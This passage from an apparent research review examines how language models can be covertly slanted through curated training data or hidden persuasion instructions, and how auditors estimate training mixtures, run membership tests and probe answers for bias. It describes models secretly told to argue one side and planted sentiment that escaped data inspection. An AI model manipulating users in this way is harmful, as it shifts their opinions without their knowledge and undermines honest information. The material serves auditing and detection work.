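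Few people noticed the bias. According to Science News, about three-quarters of those who received suggestions called them "reasonable and balanced". Most also denied that the assistant had influenced their thinking. In the second experiment, the researchers warned some participants about the bias before they wrote and told others immediately afterwards. Neither reduced the shift. "Nothing helped," Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, says in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*.

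The team had expected the advance warning to work, because similar warnings have helped people resist misinformation. It may have failed because a warning alerts people to bias without giving them the other side's arguments. In the research on competing frames, seeing those arguments changed the outcome. If a model's corpus left out one side altogether, labeling its answers as possibly biased would have the same weakness.

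An earlier experiment by the same research group had similar results. More than 1,500 people wrote about whether social media is good for society (Waldron 2023, *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions*). Those whose AI assistant favoured one side were twice as likely as people writing alone to write a paragraph agreeing with that side, and significantly more likely to say they held the same opinion.

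### Chatbots with and without instructions to persuade

The autocomplete assistants had instructions to favour one side. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, discussed in the previous section, also reports a later preregistered experiment that compared models with and without such instructions. The 1,523 American participants each considered one proposal on gun control, one on immigration, one on police and one on taxes. Most discussed each proposal with a chatbot for three minutes before giving their opinion on it.

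For each topic, the researchers picked the models whose answers to survey questions leaned furthest to the left or right. In some conversations, they gave the model a hidden instruction to argue for its side of the proposal. In others, they told the same models only to stay on topic and behave naturally. For comparison, some participants talked to a model that presented both sides, and others had no conversation.

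Telling the models to argue for a position made a large difference. Compared with participants who had a neutral conversation or none, the odds of choosing the conservative position were 2.16 times as high after a conversation with a model told to argue for it, and 0.65 times as high after one with a model told to argue for the liberal position. Without the instruction, the odds ratios were 0.97 for conservative-leaning models and 0.99 for liberal-leaning ones, so neither group had a detectable effect. The instruction added 10.6 percentage points to the models' influence, which was estimated at −0.2 points without it.

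The study was large enough to make the second result informative. The researchers decided in advance that the smallest effect worth detecting between conservative- and liberal-leaning models was an odds ratio of about 1.56. For models without instructions, the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.82 to 1.17, which excludes an effect that large. Elsewhere in the results, an odds ratio of 1.48 corresponds to 3.5 percentage points, so the upper limit of 1.17 would be roughly 1.4 points. An effect of about one point therefore remains possible. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* cites research in which the average campaign advertisement changed vote choice by 0.8 to 2.3 points, depending on the election, though voting and support for a policy are different outcomes.

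### Which result applies to a slanted corpus

Neither the autocomplete study nor the chatbot study used a model that researchers had slanted through its corpus. Such a model would be more like the chatbots without instructions, in that nothing would tell it to argue for a side. A model with that instruction can select the best points for its side and keep returning to them, whereas a model trained on more text about a dam's jobs than its evictions may only mention the jobs first, and has no instruction to defend the dam if the user objects. The leanings of the chatbots without instructions also came from their training, although post-training may account for much of them.

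But these chatbots may have shown participants very little slant. Only 50% of their conversations ended on the side that their survey answers had predicted, which is the rate expected by chance, compared with 60% when they were instructed to argue. In another part of the study, three language models judged answers to political questions that real ChatGPT users had asked, and rated between 64% and 81% of each model's answers as neutral. A model that takes a clear position in a survey can therefore be fairly balanced in conversation. The experiment is good evidence that the ordinary leanings of current models have little immediate effect on views about well-known policies, but it is much weaker evidence about the effect of a strong slant that someone has deliberately created.

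Such a slant could be more obvious in a model's answers. After Waight and colleagues trained Llama 2 on scripted Chinese news, it described China as a democracy without being instructed to defend the government. A model like this might influence readers more than the chatbots without instructions did, but Waight and colleagues did not measure how its answers affected people.

Omission also differs from both conditions in the chatbot experiment. The models could explain either side of the gun-control debate, and most participants had probably heard both sides before. If the corpus contained nothing about the displaced villagers, neither the model nor most users could supply the villagers' side. In New Haven, less knowledgeable viewers were easier to influence. The chatbot experiment found no reliable difference in how easily people were influenced by their interest in politics or the range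 of news they followed, but it covered only familiar topics.

The question participants answered matters too. People's support for a proposal could stay the same while their idea of what is at stake changes, as it did when the viewers in New Haven began to judge Carter more by his record on defence. To test this for the dam, researchers could train two models on corpora that differed only in their documents about it, let people ask each model about the dam, then have them list its main effects and count how many mentioned the evictions.

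These people would also need to use the models more than once. The chatbot experiment measured opinions right after a single conversation, and the autocomplete experiments measured only short-term effects. The influence of a single advertisement usually fades within days or weeks, and the effect of one conversation may too. But people return to the same assistant, and repeated use could renew a small effect before it disappeared.

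## Estimating an undisclosed training mixture from the finished model

Readers seldom notice a slant, so finding one is mostly up to people who can examine the model or its training data. Auditors can count the documents in an open corpus directly, but when the corpus is secret, an outsider has to infer its makeup from what the developer releases, such as the model's tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens) and the model's output.

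### Reading shares off a tokenizer

Developers often publish a closed model's tokenizer so that customers can estimate what a query will cost. Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Data Mixture Inference* that the tokenizer also reveals the make-up of the text used to train it.

Nearly all language models use byte-pair encoding to divide text into tokens. The method splits a large sample of text into words, and the words into bytes, which in English are single characters. It then finds the most frequent pair of neighbours, joins it into one token wherever it occurs, and repeats the count. The result is an ordered list of tens of thousands of merges. In GPT-4o's list, the 52nd merge joins a semicolon to a line break. That pair is common in code and rare in prose, so the sample must have contained a lot of code.

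Each merge sets a limit on the shares. Suppose that the sample mixes n categories with shares α₁ to αₙ, and that a pair p occurs *c*ᵢ(p) times in a fixed amount of text from category i. If the tokenizer merged the pair m at some step, then m was at least as frequent as every other pair p at that point:

α₁*c*₁(m) + … + αₙ*c*ₙ(m) ≥ α₁*c*₁(p) + … + αₙ*c*ₙ(p).

In this illustration, a tokenizer is trained on a sample of English prose and code, where α is the share of prose. The pair "th" occurs 30 times per thousand characters in prose and 5 in code, while the semicolon pair occurs 0 times in prose and 20 in code. If the tokenizer merged "th" first, then 30α + 5(1 − α) ≥ 20(1 − α), so α is at least one third. If it then merged the semicolon pair before "in", which occurs 15 times in prose and 5 in code, then 20(1 − α) ≥ 15α + 5(1 − α), so α is at most one half. These two merges narrow the share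 of prose to between 33% and 50%, and thousands more narrow it much further. Because the outsider's counts come from other samples of prose and code, some of the limits contradict each other, so the method picks the shares that violate these limits by the smallest total amount.

Hayase and colleagues tested this on tokenizers they had trained on known mixtures. With five natural languages, the typical error in a language's share was about 0.02 percentage points. With five kinds of English text (Wikipedia, web pages, books, code and academic papers), it was about 1.3 points, where random guessing would be off by about 20. They also applied the method to commercial tokenizers, and estimated that 39% of the text used to train GPT-4o's tokenizer was not in English and that about 60% of the text used to train GPT-3.5's and Claude's was code.

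These shares describe the tokenizer's training sample, which can differ from the data the model later trained on. Meta, for instance, copied the first 100,000 merges of Llama 3's tokenizer from GPT-3.5's, so those merges reflect OpenAI's data. A developer could also build the tokenizer from a balanced corpus and train the model on a slanted one. Even if both used the same text, the merge list would not show which words appear together, such as whether "dam" tends to occur near "jobs" or near "evicted", because merges never cross word boundaries.

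### Recognising a corpus in the model's own writing

The text a model writes is closer to what it learned. In *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training*, Mansour and Heckel (2024) first trained a small classifier (160 million parameters) to tell which public corpus a passage came from, using corpora that different teams had filtered from Common Crawl. It was right 75% of the time for three similar corpora (C4, FineWeb and RefinedWeb), where guessing would give 33%. On C4 and FineWeb alone it reached about 88%, while two machine-learning researchers who had studied examples averaged 63%.

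Much of this fingerprint is unrelated to the passages' meaning. When GPT-4o mini rewrote the passages from C4 and FineWeb and dropped unnecessary formatting, classification accuracy fell from 87% to 66%. A classifier given only each passage's word counts reached 63%. The DCLM corpus was easy to recognise partly because its text extractor had put blank lines between sentences.

The fingerprints carry over to the text that models generate. Mansour and Heckel took three base models, each trained on one corpus, and generated text from each with a single token as the prompt. The classifier, trained only on the original corpora, identified the right corpus for 89% of the generated passages, almost as often as for real text.

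They then used the same idea to estimate a training mixture. They took two 1.3-billion-parameter models trained on known blends of up to seven sources, including books, code and Wikipedia. They collected 2,048 passages from each model and counted how many the classifier assigned to each source. The counts came close to the true shares for most sources. One model had never trained on scientific papers from arXiv or on the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, and the classifier assigned almost none of its passages to either. Text that a model generates freely can therefore suggest that a developer left out an entire source, at least when that source has a distinctive style.

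Mansour and Heckel point out that classification works poorly when two corpora contain the same sources in different proportions. Thinning the dam documents creates this problem by raising the share about jobs from 50% to 71%. The best possible rule for classifying a single dam document is to guess "thinned" if it is about jobs and "full" otherwise, which is right only about 61% of the time. For documents on any other subject, classification does no better than chance.

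The method also needs a base model, because an assistant that receives one random token tends to reply with an offer of help. Mansour and Heckel instead gave several assistants the same requests from a public fine-tuning dataset and compared their answers. The small classifier could not tell GPT-4o from DeepSeek-V3, and a much stronger one still made errors 30% of the time. The small classifier could separate the other pairs fairly well. Mansour and Heckel suspect that DeepSeek trained its model on answers from GPT-4o. An assistant's answers may therefore reveal more about its post-training than about its pretraining corpus.

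### Correcting the classifier's errors

Counting labels gives a wrong estimate if the classifier confuses one category with another. Luo, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *LLMSurgeon*, measure this confusion on text whose category is known and then correct for it. Suppose that a classifier labels 90% of the text from domain A as A, but also labels 20% of the text from domain B as A. If the true share of A in the model's output is π, the share of passages labelled A will be

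0.90π + 0.20(1 − π).

If 55% of the passages carry the label A, then

π = (0.55 − 0.20) / (0.90 − 0.20) = 0.50.

The raw count would have put A at 55%. With more domains, the same calculation uses a table of the average probability that the classifier assigns to each label for each true domain. It then finds the shares, none negative and all adding up to 1, that best reproduce the observed labels.

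This correction relies on the label-shift assumption, which allows the shares of the domains to differ between the reference text and the model's output but requires the text within each domain to look the same in both. If the model's news articles looked less like news than real ones do, the 90% would no longer apply.

The correction also magnifies errors when two domains resemble each other. In the example, an error of 1 percentage point in the observed 55% changes the estimate by 1.4 points, because the calculation divides by 0.70. If the classifier labelled 60% of A and 50% of B as A, the calculation would divide by 0.10, and the same error would change the estimate by 10 points.

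Luo and colleagues tested the method on models with published mixtures. Their score, overlap accuracy, is

1 − ½ Σ |αₖ − π̂ₖ|,

where αₖ is the true share of domain k and π̂ₖ the estimate. It equals 100% for a perfect estimate. The last column of the table gives the score for simply guessing that the whole corpus belongs to its largest category, calculated from the published shares.

| Model | Categories | LLMSurgeon | Guessing only the largest category |
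|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 1B | 6 sources | 94.5% | 81.1% |
| LLaMA 7B | 6 sources | 95.1% | 81.6% |
| Amber 13B | 6 sources | 78.9% | 68.5% |
| Olmo 3 | 6 sources | 86.4% | 76.9% |
| Pythia 12B | 17 sources | 66.0% | 34.1% |
| StarCoder 15.5B | 87 programming languages | 30.4% | 13.0% |

Olmo 3 is the fairest test, because the team fixed all the method's settings on earlier Olmo models before trying it on Olmo 3. The method estimated that web pages made up 75.4% of the corpus, close to the true 76.9%, but it was far off on smaller sources. It estimated books at 3.4% when they made up 12.6%, and Wikipedia at 8.3% when it made up 0.04%. The method can therefore score well overall and still make large errors in the kind of small category where a slant is likely to be.

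Unusual mixtures may be harder to estimate too. In a separate experiment with small GPT-2 models and seven sources, accuracy was 88% for a corpus that was mostly web pages but 50% for one that was 70% books. When the team used the method to separate C4 from the rest of Common Crawl in LLaMA 7B's data, accuracy fell from 95% to 42%. C4 is a filtered part of Common Crawl, so the two contain similar text. An outsider looking for selective filtering within one source would face the same difficulty.

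### When the change is inside a category

Now suppose that A is news, that it makes up half the corpus, and that a curator replaces half the news articles with others that frame events differently. For example, the curator might replace articles about the evictions a dam caused with articles about the jobs it created. Because the new articles are still news, the classifier still labels 90% of them as news. The observed share stays at 55% and the estimate stays at 50%, so the method does not detect the change.

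A swap that did affect the labels would make the estimate misleading. If the classifier recognised only 70% of the new articles as news, its recognition rate for all news would drop to 80%, and it would label 50% of the passages as news. The formula would then give (0.50 − 0.20) / 0.70, or about 43%. An inspector would conclude that the corpus contained less news, when only the slant of the news had changed.

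Finer categories could in principle fix this, but developers usually define domains by source, which Chen and colleagues consider too coarse. They describe an alternative in which software groups documents of similar meaning, a language model names the topic of each group, and a classifier sorts the whole corpus by topic. Even then, both accounts of the dam would probably fall under one topic, as they would in Olmo 3's sorting.

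To measure the slant, an inspector would need a separate category for each of the two accounts, with labelled examples, and so would already have to know about the evictions. A classifier must place every passage in one of its existing categories, so it would misclassify an account that nobody had anticipated. The two accounts would also have to differ enough in wording for the classifier to separate them reliably.

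Toxic text meets these conditions. Luo and colleagues replaced 5%, 10% or 20% of the training text of small GPT-2 models with toxic text and added a "toxic" category to the classifier. The method estimated the toxic share at 7.9%, 12.0% and 22.7%, respectively. The estimates are in the right order, but each is 2 to 3 percentage points too high. Tice and colleagues changed their models' behaviour with roughly 1% of tokens, a share that an error of this size would obscure.

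Like a random sample, free-running text would hardly ever mention the dam. If one passage in 300,000 did, collecting the roughly 100 needed to tell a 50% share of jobs from a 71% share would take about 30 million passages. Asking the model to write about dams would require far fewer passages, but the request itself affects what the model writes, so an inspector would be testing the model's answers rather than estimating its training mixture. When Luo and colleagues replaced their neutral prompts with ones that called for expository writing, accuracy for Olmo 1B fell from 94% to 23%.

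All the models in the table are base models, and Luo and colleagues warn that extensive post-training may distort the estimates.

### Testing whether a model trained on a known document

An outsider who has a particular document can ask the narrower question of whether the model trained on it. Membership tests address this question by using the fact that a model usually predicts text from its training data slightly better than comparable new text. *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models* (Niu, Ge and Huang, 2026) sets out a procedure for single documents and whole collections.

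The researchers cut each document into chunks and calculate several scores for each chunk, such as how well the model predicts its tokens on average and how well it predicts the least predictable ones. They combine these scores into one, using a formula fitted to documents for which they know whether the model trained on them. They then compare the combined score with the scores of chunks that the model certainly did not train on. The chunk's p-value is roughly the share of those unused chunks that score at least as high, so a small p-value suggests that the model trained on the chunk.

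The next step combines the J chunks of a document into one score:

T = [cot(π*p*₁) + … + cot(π*p*_J)] / J,

where π is the usual circle constant. The cotangent becomes very large when *p* is close to 0, so one strongly recognised passage can decide the result. With eight chunks, a single p-value of 0.001 and seven of 0.5 give a score of about 40, while eight p-values of 0.2 give only 1.4. A plain average of the p-values would rank these two documents the other way round. Finally, the researchers compare the document's score with those of whole documents that the model did not train on.

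This test was tried on Pythia 6.9B with scientific papers, some from the model's training corpus and some held out of it. With the threshold set to wrongly flag 1% of the held-out papers, the test identified 15.6% of the papers used in training, compared with 4.2% for average predictability alone.

A positive result is therefore much more informative than a negative one. Suppose an inspector thinks there is a 50% chance that a model trained on a court ruling about the evictions. At the accuracy measured for scientific papers, a positive result would raise that probability to 94%, while a negative result would lower it only to 46%, because the test misses most of the documents that a model has trained on.

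Collections give a stronger signal than individual documents because many weak traces add up. Niu and colleagues compare the scores of a collection with those of unused documents. When half the papers in a collection came from the training data, the comparison detected a difference for about 75% of 30-paper collections and all 100-paper collections. But a list of the individual papers most likely to be in the training data contained fewer than 10% of the papers that were.

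An inspector with 100 documents about the evictions and 100 about the jobs could use this test to check whether the developer had excluded either group entirely. A clear signal for the jobs documents and none for the evictions documents would suggest that the developer had left out the evictions documents. If the developer had dropped only 60% of them, the test would probably still detect both groups, because it does not estimate how much of each group the model trained on. Adding up membership results is a poor way to estimate shares of the training data. In Luo and colleagues' comparison, the best such method scored 48% on Olmo 1B, while guessing that everything is web text scored 81%.

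These tests also require the probability the model gives each token and a set of similar documents that it certainly did not train on. For a closed model, the inspector could use documents published after its release. But Niu and colleagues caution that differences between the two sets in date, topic or source can change the scores even if the model trained on neither. For example, later court rulings might deal with different kinds of dispute.

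A membership test, like the surprisal comparison for historical models, can only check a text the tester already has, so it cannot produce a list of what a developer left out. If nobody outside the region has kept the villagers' testimony, nobody can check whether it was in the corpus.

### What European law requires developers to disclose

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, and covers every stage from pretraining to post-training. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) specifies what the summary must contain:

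- **Size:** one of three ranges. For text, these are under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, and over 10 trillion.
- **Public datasets:** the name of each one that makes up more than 3% of all the public data of its type, such as text or images, with a general description of the rest.
- **Scraped websites:** the types of site and content, and the names of the top 10% of domains by amount of content. Small companies may list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer.
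- **Licensed data:** whether the developer has licensing agreements with rightsholders, and for what type of content.
- **Synthetic data:** the names of the commercially available models that produced it.

A list like this could reveal that a whole source is missing. If it included the power company's website but not the regional newspaper's, the villagers would have reason to ask why, though the newspaper might be too small for the top 10%. The Commission recommends that developers tell rightsholders on request whether they used content from an unlisted site, but this is voluntary.

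The list would not reveal weighting or selective removal within a source. The notice says that developers need not disclose the exact mix of their data, and it treats the precise way they curate it as confidential. A developer could train on the jobs articles from a newspaper 2.5 times, or delete most of its articles about the evictions, and the list would still include the newspaper's domain and the size range would stay the same.

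Two parts of the template come closer to covering data selection. A developer that used only part of a large public dataset must describe its general approach to choosing that part, but a phrase such as "filtered for quality" might be enough. Developers must also describe how they removed illegal content, but this requirement expressly excludes other data selection, such as filtering to make a model more capable. A summary would reveal the thinning of the dam documents only if it stated how many documents the developer kept and removed for each source and topic, and how often the kept ones appeared in training. Even then, someone would have to examine the removed documents to see which account they gave.

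The duty to publish a summary of training content has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, while models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) reports an exhaustive search that found only five summaries by 12 January 2026, none of them from a major developer.

The EU's AI Office has been able to enforce the rules since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Office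 can check whether a developer has filled in the template correctly, but it will not check whether particular works were in the training data.

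## Testing a model's answers for slant and omission

An outsider can test a model's answers when published summaries and estimates of the training mixture reveal too little. This is also worthwhile for someone who has the data, because Draganov, Dur and colleagues found in *Phantom Transfer* (2026) that inspecting training data missed some planted sentiment.

A single answer is poor evidence of slant. An answer that mentions the jobs a dam created may omit the evictions it caused only because the answer is short. Testers therefore need something to compare it with. Waight and colleagues compared answers in Chinese and English. Other testers compare one model with another, or a model's answers to two matching requests.

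### Answers that are uniform and unusual

*Propaganda AI* (Min, Pham and colleagues, 2026) describes RAVEN, an audit that compares models using only their answers. It looks for subjects on which a model takes nearly the same stance however the tester phrases the question, while other models answer differently. A search for the rare trigger phrases of ordinary backdoors would miss this behaviour, because the cue is a common concept, such as an ideology or a public figure.

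RAVEN groups a model's answers to several paraphrases of a question by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other. An answer that mentions both jobs and evictions implies one that mentions only jobs, but not the reverse, so these two would go into different groups. If *p*ₖ is the share of answers in group k, the semantic entropy is

H = −Σ *p*ₖ ln *p*ₖ.

The entropy of a model's answers is zero when they all mean the same thing and rises as they spread over more groups of meaning. RAVEN flags a model when this entropy is low and the model's answers differ from those of other models.

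Suppose each answer about the dam presents it either as a source of jobs or as a cause of evictions. A model that gives each answer half the time has an entropy of ln 2, or about 0.69. If the developer had excluded every document about the evictions, all the answers would be about jobs and the entropy would be zero. But if the developer had removed only some of those documents, so that 71% of the answers were about jobs, the entropy would be 0.60, only slightly lower than the balanced model's. This kind of audit is therefore much better at detecting exclusion than at detecting a change in proportions.

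Min and colleagues audited five families of models on twelve sensitive topics, with 360 prompts per model. In nine of the topics, they found recurrent divergences that were specific to one model. To check that an ordinary concept can trigger a uniform stance, they also trained this behaviour into a model by fine-tuning it on a small biased corpus without any rare trigger. This shows that the behaviour is possible, but fine-tuning an existing model is more direct than curating its pretraining data.

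Because divergences appeared in three-quarters of the topics, a flag is a reason to look more closely rather than a sign of manipulation. The flagged model is also just the unusual one, which may not be the slanted one. If only one developer had obtained the regional newspaper's archive, its model might be the only one to mention the evictions consistently, and RAVEN could flag it.

### Mirrored requests

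A tester can look for slant without comparing models by giving one model the same request about two opposing subjects. Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, use such pairs to measure what they call covert political bias, meaning unequal treatment of counterpart topics from opposite political sides. When they asked GPT-5.5 to criticise Christianity, it wrote a long list of harms. When they asked it to criticise Islam, it declined to attack the religion as a whole and offered a narrower criticism of particular laws and movements. A reader who saw only one of the answers might find it reasonable.

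The researchers list 38 techniques that can produce such differences, in seven categories.

| Category | Example of a technique |
|---|---|
| Information selection | Describing a policy's costs and ignoring its benefits |
| Framing and emphasis | Burying a point in the middle of a paragraph |
| Linguistic manipulation | Writing that one side "stated" something and the other "claimed" it |
| Agency and causality | Writing "mistakes were made" without naming who made them |
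| Sourcing and authority | Relying on experts from one side only |
| Rhetorical deflection | Answering a criticism by pointing to the same fault in an opponent |
| Epistemic double standards | Attaching caveats only to one side's claims |

The first category is the closest to a slanted corpus, and it includes leaving out background a reader needs to understand an event.

The test uses 50 pairs of subjects, including socialism and capitalism, Barack Obama and Ronald Reagan, and *The Guardian* and the *Daily Mail*. It puts each pair into five request templates, such as "Argue that … is …", with each of the words "good", "bad", "right" and "wrong", which gives 1,000 pairs of requests. A judging model compares the two answers in each pair and rates the bias in their rhetoric as none, slight or frequent. The average of these ratings is the tested model's sentiment consistency. The judging model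 also rates each answer separately as unhelpful, partly helpful or helpful, and the average of those ratings is the tested model's helpfulness consistency.

Both scores are necessary because a model can score well on one while giving bad answers. A model that hedges on every request is balanced but useless, while one that argues enthusiastically for whatever the user wants is helpful but may be manipulative whichever side it argues.

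The second score doesn't measure consistency directly, however. Suppose the three ratings count as 0%, 50% and 100%. A model that always helped one side and never helped the other would score 50%, and so would a model that partly helped both. To tell the two models apart, a tester has to look at the ratings for each side.

Phan and colleagues then trained Qwen3-14B to be more consistent, using reinforcement learning on about 1,000 prompts. For half of the prompts, Gemini 3.1 Pro had written one left-leaning and one right-leaning answer, and Qwen3-14B earned the highest reward for an answer midway between them. The team multiplied this reward by a helpfulness score, so evasive answers earned little. For the other prompts, the reward depended only on helpfulness. A different model, GPT-5.5, judged the final tests.

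| Model | Sentiment consistency | Helpfulness consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, before training | 20.9% | 51.6% |
| Qwen3-14B, after training | 61.5% | 95.1% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 47.4% | 87.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.5% | 72.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 39.3% | 64.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.0% | 76.3% |
| Grok 4.3 | 25.2% | 71.5% |

The trained model did better than every commercial model tested. It also improved from 82% to 98% on a separate set of paired requests from Anthropic, so it had not merely learned the format of this test. But it averaged 61.5% on this test, so the judge must still have found at least slight bias in more than a third of the pairs. Instructions alone achieved less. When the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.7 the even-handedness instructions from Anthropic's chat service, sentiment consistency rose to 50.8% but helpfulness consistency fell to 52.4%.

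Some of the measured inconsistency may be justified, because the paired subjects are not equivalent. An honest critic could have more to say against Nick Fuentes than against Hasan Piker, or against the War on Drugs than against drug decriminalisation. The pairs all come from American and Western politics. "Balanced" in the training means halfway between two answers that Gemini wrote, so any asymmetry between those answers would carry over to the trained model, a risk that Phan and colleagues acknowledge.

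For detecting a slant from curation, the larger limitation is that every request tells the model which verdict to argue for. The test can show that a model argues better for one side, but not which side it would bring up unprompted. A tester could adapt the method by asking an open question about the suspect dam and about a similar dam in a rival country. If both dams had displaced about the same number of people but the model regularly mentioned evictions only for the foreign one, that would be suspicious.

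A model that passes a test for balance could still have learned from a slanted corpus, because training that rewards balanced answers doesn't supply facts that the corpus left out.

### The tester's own words

Models also echo the wording of a question, which is the main confound in these tests. In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) asked ten models about ten contentious topics in the United States, Britain and Australia. They wrote two versions of each question that differed only in politically loaded terms, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants". They scored the answers on a five-point scale from one side of the issue to the other.

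Answers to the two versions differed by 0.74 points on average, in the direction of the term used. Changing the term reversed which side the model supported in 16.9% of matched pairs for the seven open-weight models and 4.2% for the three closed models. The closed models differed widely. In the multiple-choice version, GPT-6 Luna changed sides in 20.9% of pairs, while Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did so in at most 0.9%. The terms are not exact synonyms, so a model may be responding partly to what a term implies.

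Assumptions in the question had a larger effect, of 1.14 points on average. One question, for example, first mentioned either the pressure that immigration puts on public services or its contribution to economic growth. When a short biography described the user as liberal rather than conservative, the average answer moved 0.61 to 1.48 points towards the liberal side, depending on the model. The user's race, gender, age and education had little effect.

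These shifts are large enough to make a model look slanted when it isn't, or to hide a real slant. If a tester asks one model about the people whom a dam "displaced" and another about those whom the government "resettled", the difference in their answers may come entirely from the wording of the question. Comparing answers across languages can cause the same problem, because the standard word for something in one language may be loaded in another. Mirrored requests can also contain loaded terms. The pairs that Phan and colleagues use include "Pro-Choice" with "Pro-Life", and "Gun Control" with "Second Amendment Rights", which are each side's own labels.

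A sound test therefore puts every question to every model in several wordings and compares the models only within the same wording. Averaging over opposing terms is not enough to find a model's neutral position. Compared with questions from national election surveys, wording and assumptions that favoured one side moved the answers 0.74 points towards it, while those that favoured the other side moved them only 0.23 points the other way. (This 0.74 is a different measurement from the one above.) An average of the two would be about a quarter of a point from the answers to the survey questions.

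A model's sensitivity to terms could come from the corpus, since partisan sites use different words for the same people. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues mention this possibility, but they did not compare models at different stages of training, so they can't tell whether pretraining or post-training is responsible.

### How many answers a test needs

Answers also vary by chance. Suppose that an unslanted model favours jobs over villages in 50% of its answers and a suspect model does so in 54%. The latter is also how often the largest poisoned model in Graf and colleagues' experiment preferred the planted company after fine-tuning. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a general formula for the number of questions needed to detect a difference between two models. When each answer simply favours one side or the other, and the two sets of answers are independent, it becomes

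n = (*z*₁ + *z*₂)² [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two models' true rates. A value of 1.96 for *z*₁ limits false alarms to 5%, and a value of 0.84 for *z*₂ gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. Then

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.2484 + 0.25) / 0.04² ≈ 2,450

answers from each model. The square in the denominator makes small slants expensive to detect. To distinguish 71% from 50%, as in the thinned corpus, the tester would need only about 80 answers from each.

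The 2,450 answers have to be independent, and repeated answers to one question are not. If a question happens to invite an answer about jobs, it will do so every time. *GYROval* (2026), a paper on measuring cultural values in language models, gives the standard correction, known as the design effect:

DEFF = 1 + ρ(m − 1),

where m is the number of answers per question and ρ is the correlation between answers to the same question. A tester who asked 50 questions 49 times each would have 2,450 answers. With a correlation of 0.2, the design effect would be 10.6, and the answers would be worth only about 230 independent ones.

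Adding questions helps much more than repeating the same ones. Miller also recommends asking both models the same questions and analysing the difference on each, which removes variation that the models share. If a model exposes its word probabilities, the tester can sometimes measure its preference directly and avoid the randomness of sampling. But there may be only a few dozen different questions about one dam, so a small slant on a narrow subject could remain undetectable.

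Testing many topics also makes a false alarm more likely. With twelve topics and a 5% chance of a false alarm on each, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. The simplest correction, dividing the 5% by twelve, raises the number of answers needed per topic and model from 2,450 to about 4,300.

Ordinary comparisons of models often omit such corrections. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026), which describes software for these calculations, reanalysed a published ranking of nine models on a test with 14,042 questions. After correction for all 36 possible comparisons, three of the eight gaps between adjacent models were small enough to be due to chance.

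### A slant that every model shares

Collecting more answers won't reveal a slant that the comparison model shares. If both models favour jobs in 54% of their answers, the difference between them is zero. The ideal comparison is a model trained in exactly the same way on the original corpus, before anyone slanted it, but usually only the developer could train one. Other companies' models are a poor substitute because they are trained on much of the same web data. In the audit by Ceron and colleagues, four differently filtered datasets had very similar political leanings.

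Phan and colleagues' results show how a lean shared by several models can mislead a tester. They asked models to choose between US policy proposals, then placed the models on an axis with politicians, whose preferences another model had simulated. Joe Biden was at −9.4 and Mitt Romney at 9.5. GPT-5.5 was at −8.0, Qwen3-14B before its training at −8.1, Claude Opus 4.7 at −5.0 and Grok 4.3 at 3.0.

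The average of these four models is about −4.5. A tester who used this average as the standard for neutrality would find Claude almost neutral and Grok the most slanted, although Grok is the closest to zero. Zero is not a reliable standard either, since its position depends on which politicians the researchers included. RAVEN has the same weakness, because if every corpus lacked any mention of the evictions, every model would give a similar account of the dam and none would stand out.

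### Reviewers that miss what is missing

Testers with thousands of answers to check usually use a language model to review them. These models are much worse at detecting omissions than at detecting problems in the text.

In *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can identify missing text in a simple setting. They gave 14 models a document and a copy with about a tenth of the lines removed, then asked for the missing lines. The documents were poems, number sequences and changes to computer code. The score, F1, combines the share of missing lines that a model found with the share of its answers that were correct.

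The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, averaged 71.2%, and no model exceeded 40.0% on the code. When the team inserted extra lines instead, the three models tested this way scored about 99.5% on the poems and at least 86.2% on the code. These models are now old, but a short program could have done the task perfectly.

Fu and colleagues suspect that the cause is attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on parts of its input, because a deleted line leaves nothing to attend to. When they marked each deletion with the words "missing line", Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score rose from 66.9% to 83.3%. Models also did worse when fewer lines were missing, which suggests that a single small omission would be hard to detect.

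Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, made the task harder by not supplying the original. They showed models lists that were supposed to contain every word with a given meaning. They had added two wrong words to some lists and removed two right ones from others. Qwen2.5-7B caught 71% of the added words but supplied only 10% of the missing ones. The larger Qwen2.5-72B supplied 37.5%, but it also proposed more than five unnecessary words for every list that was already complete.

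A newer model, GPT-5.1, had the same difficulty on lists with a definite answer. The team gave it 15 words, a rule such as "contains a double letter", and a proposed list of the words that fit. It caught 94% of the wrong additions and supplied 64% of the missing words, but it also often suggested changes to correct lists. Subtracting those false alarms left 30 percentage points for additions and 9 for omissions, and the second figure was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

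Part of the reason is that any reviewer, human or machine, can check whether each item on a list belongs there, but has to think of a missing item to find it. Chen and colleagues point out that even a reviewer who never misjudged an item could not certify a list as complete without knowing how many items it should have or what they are.

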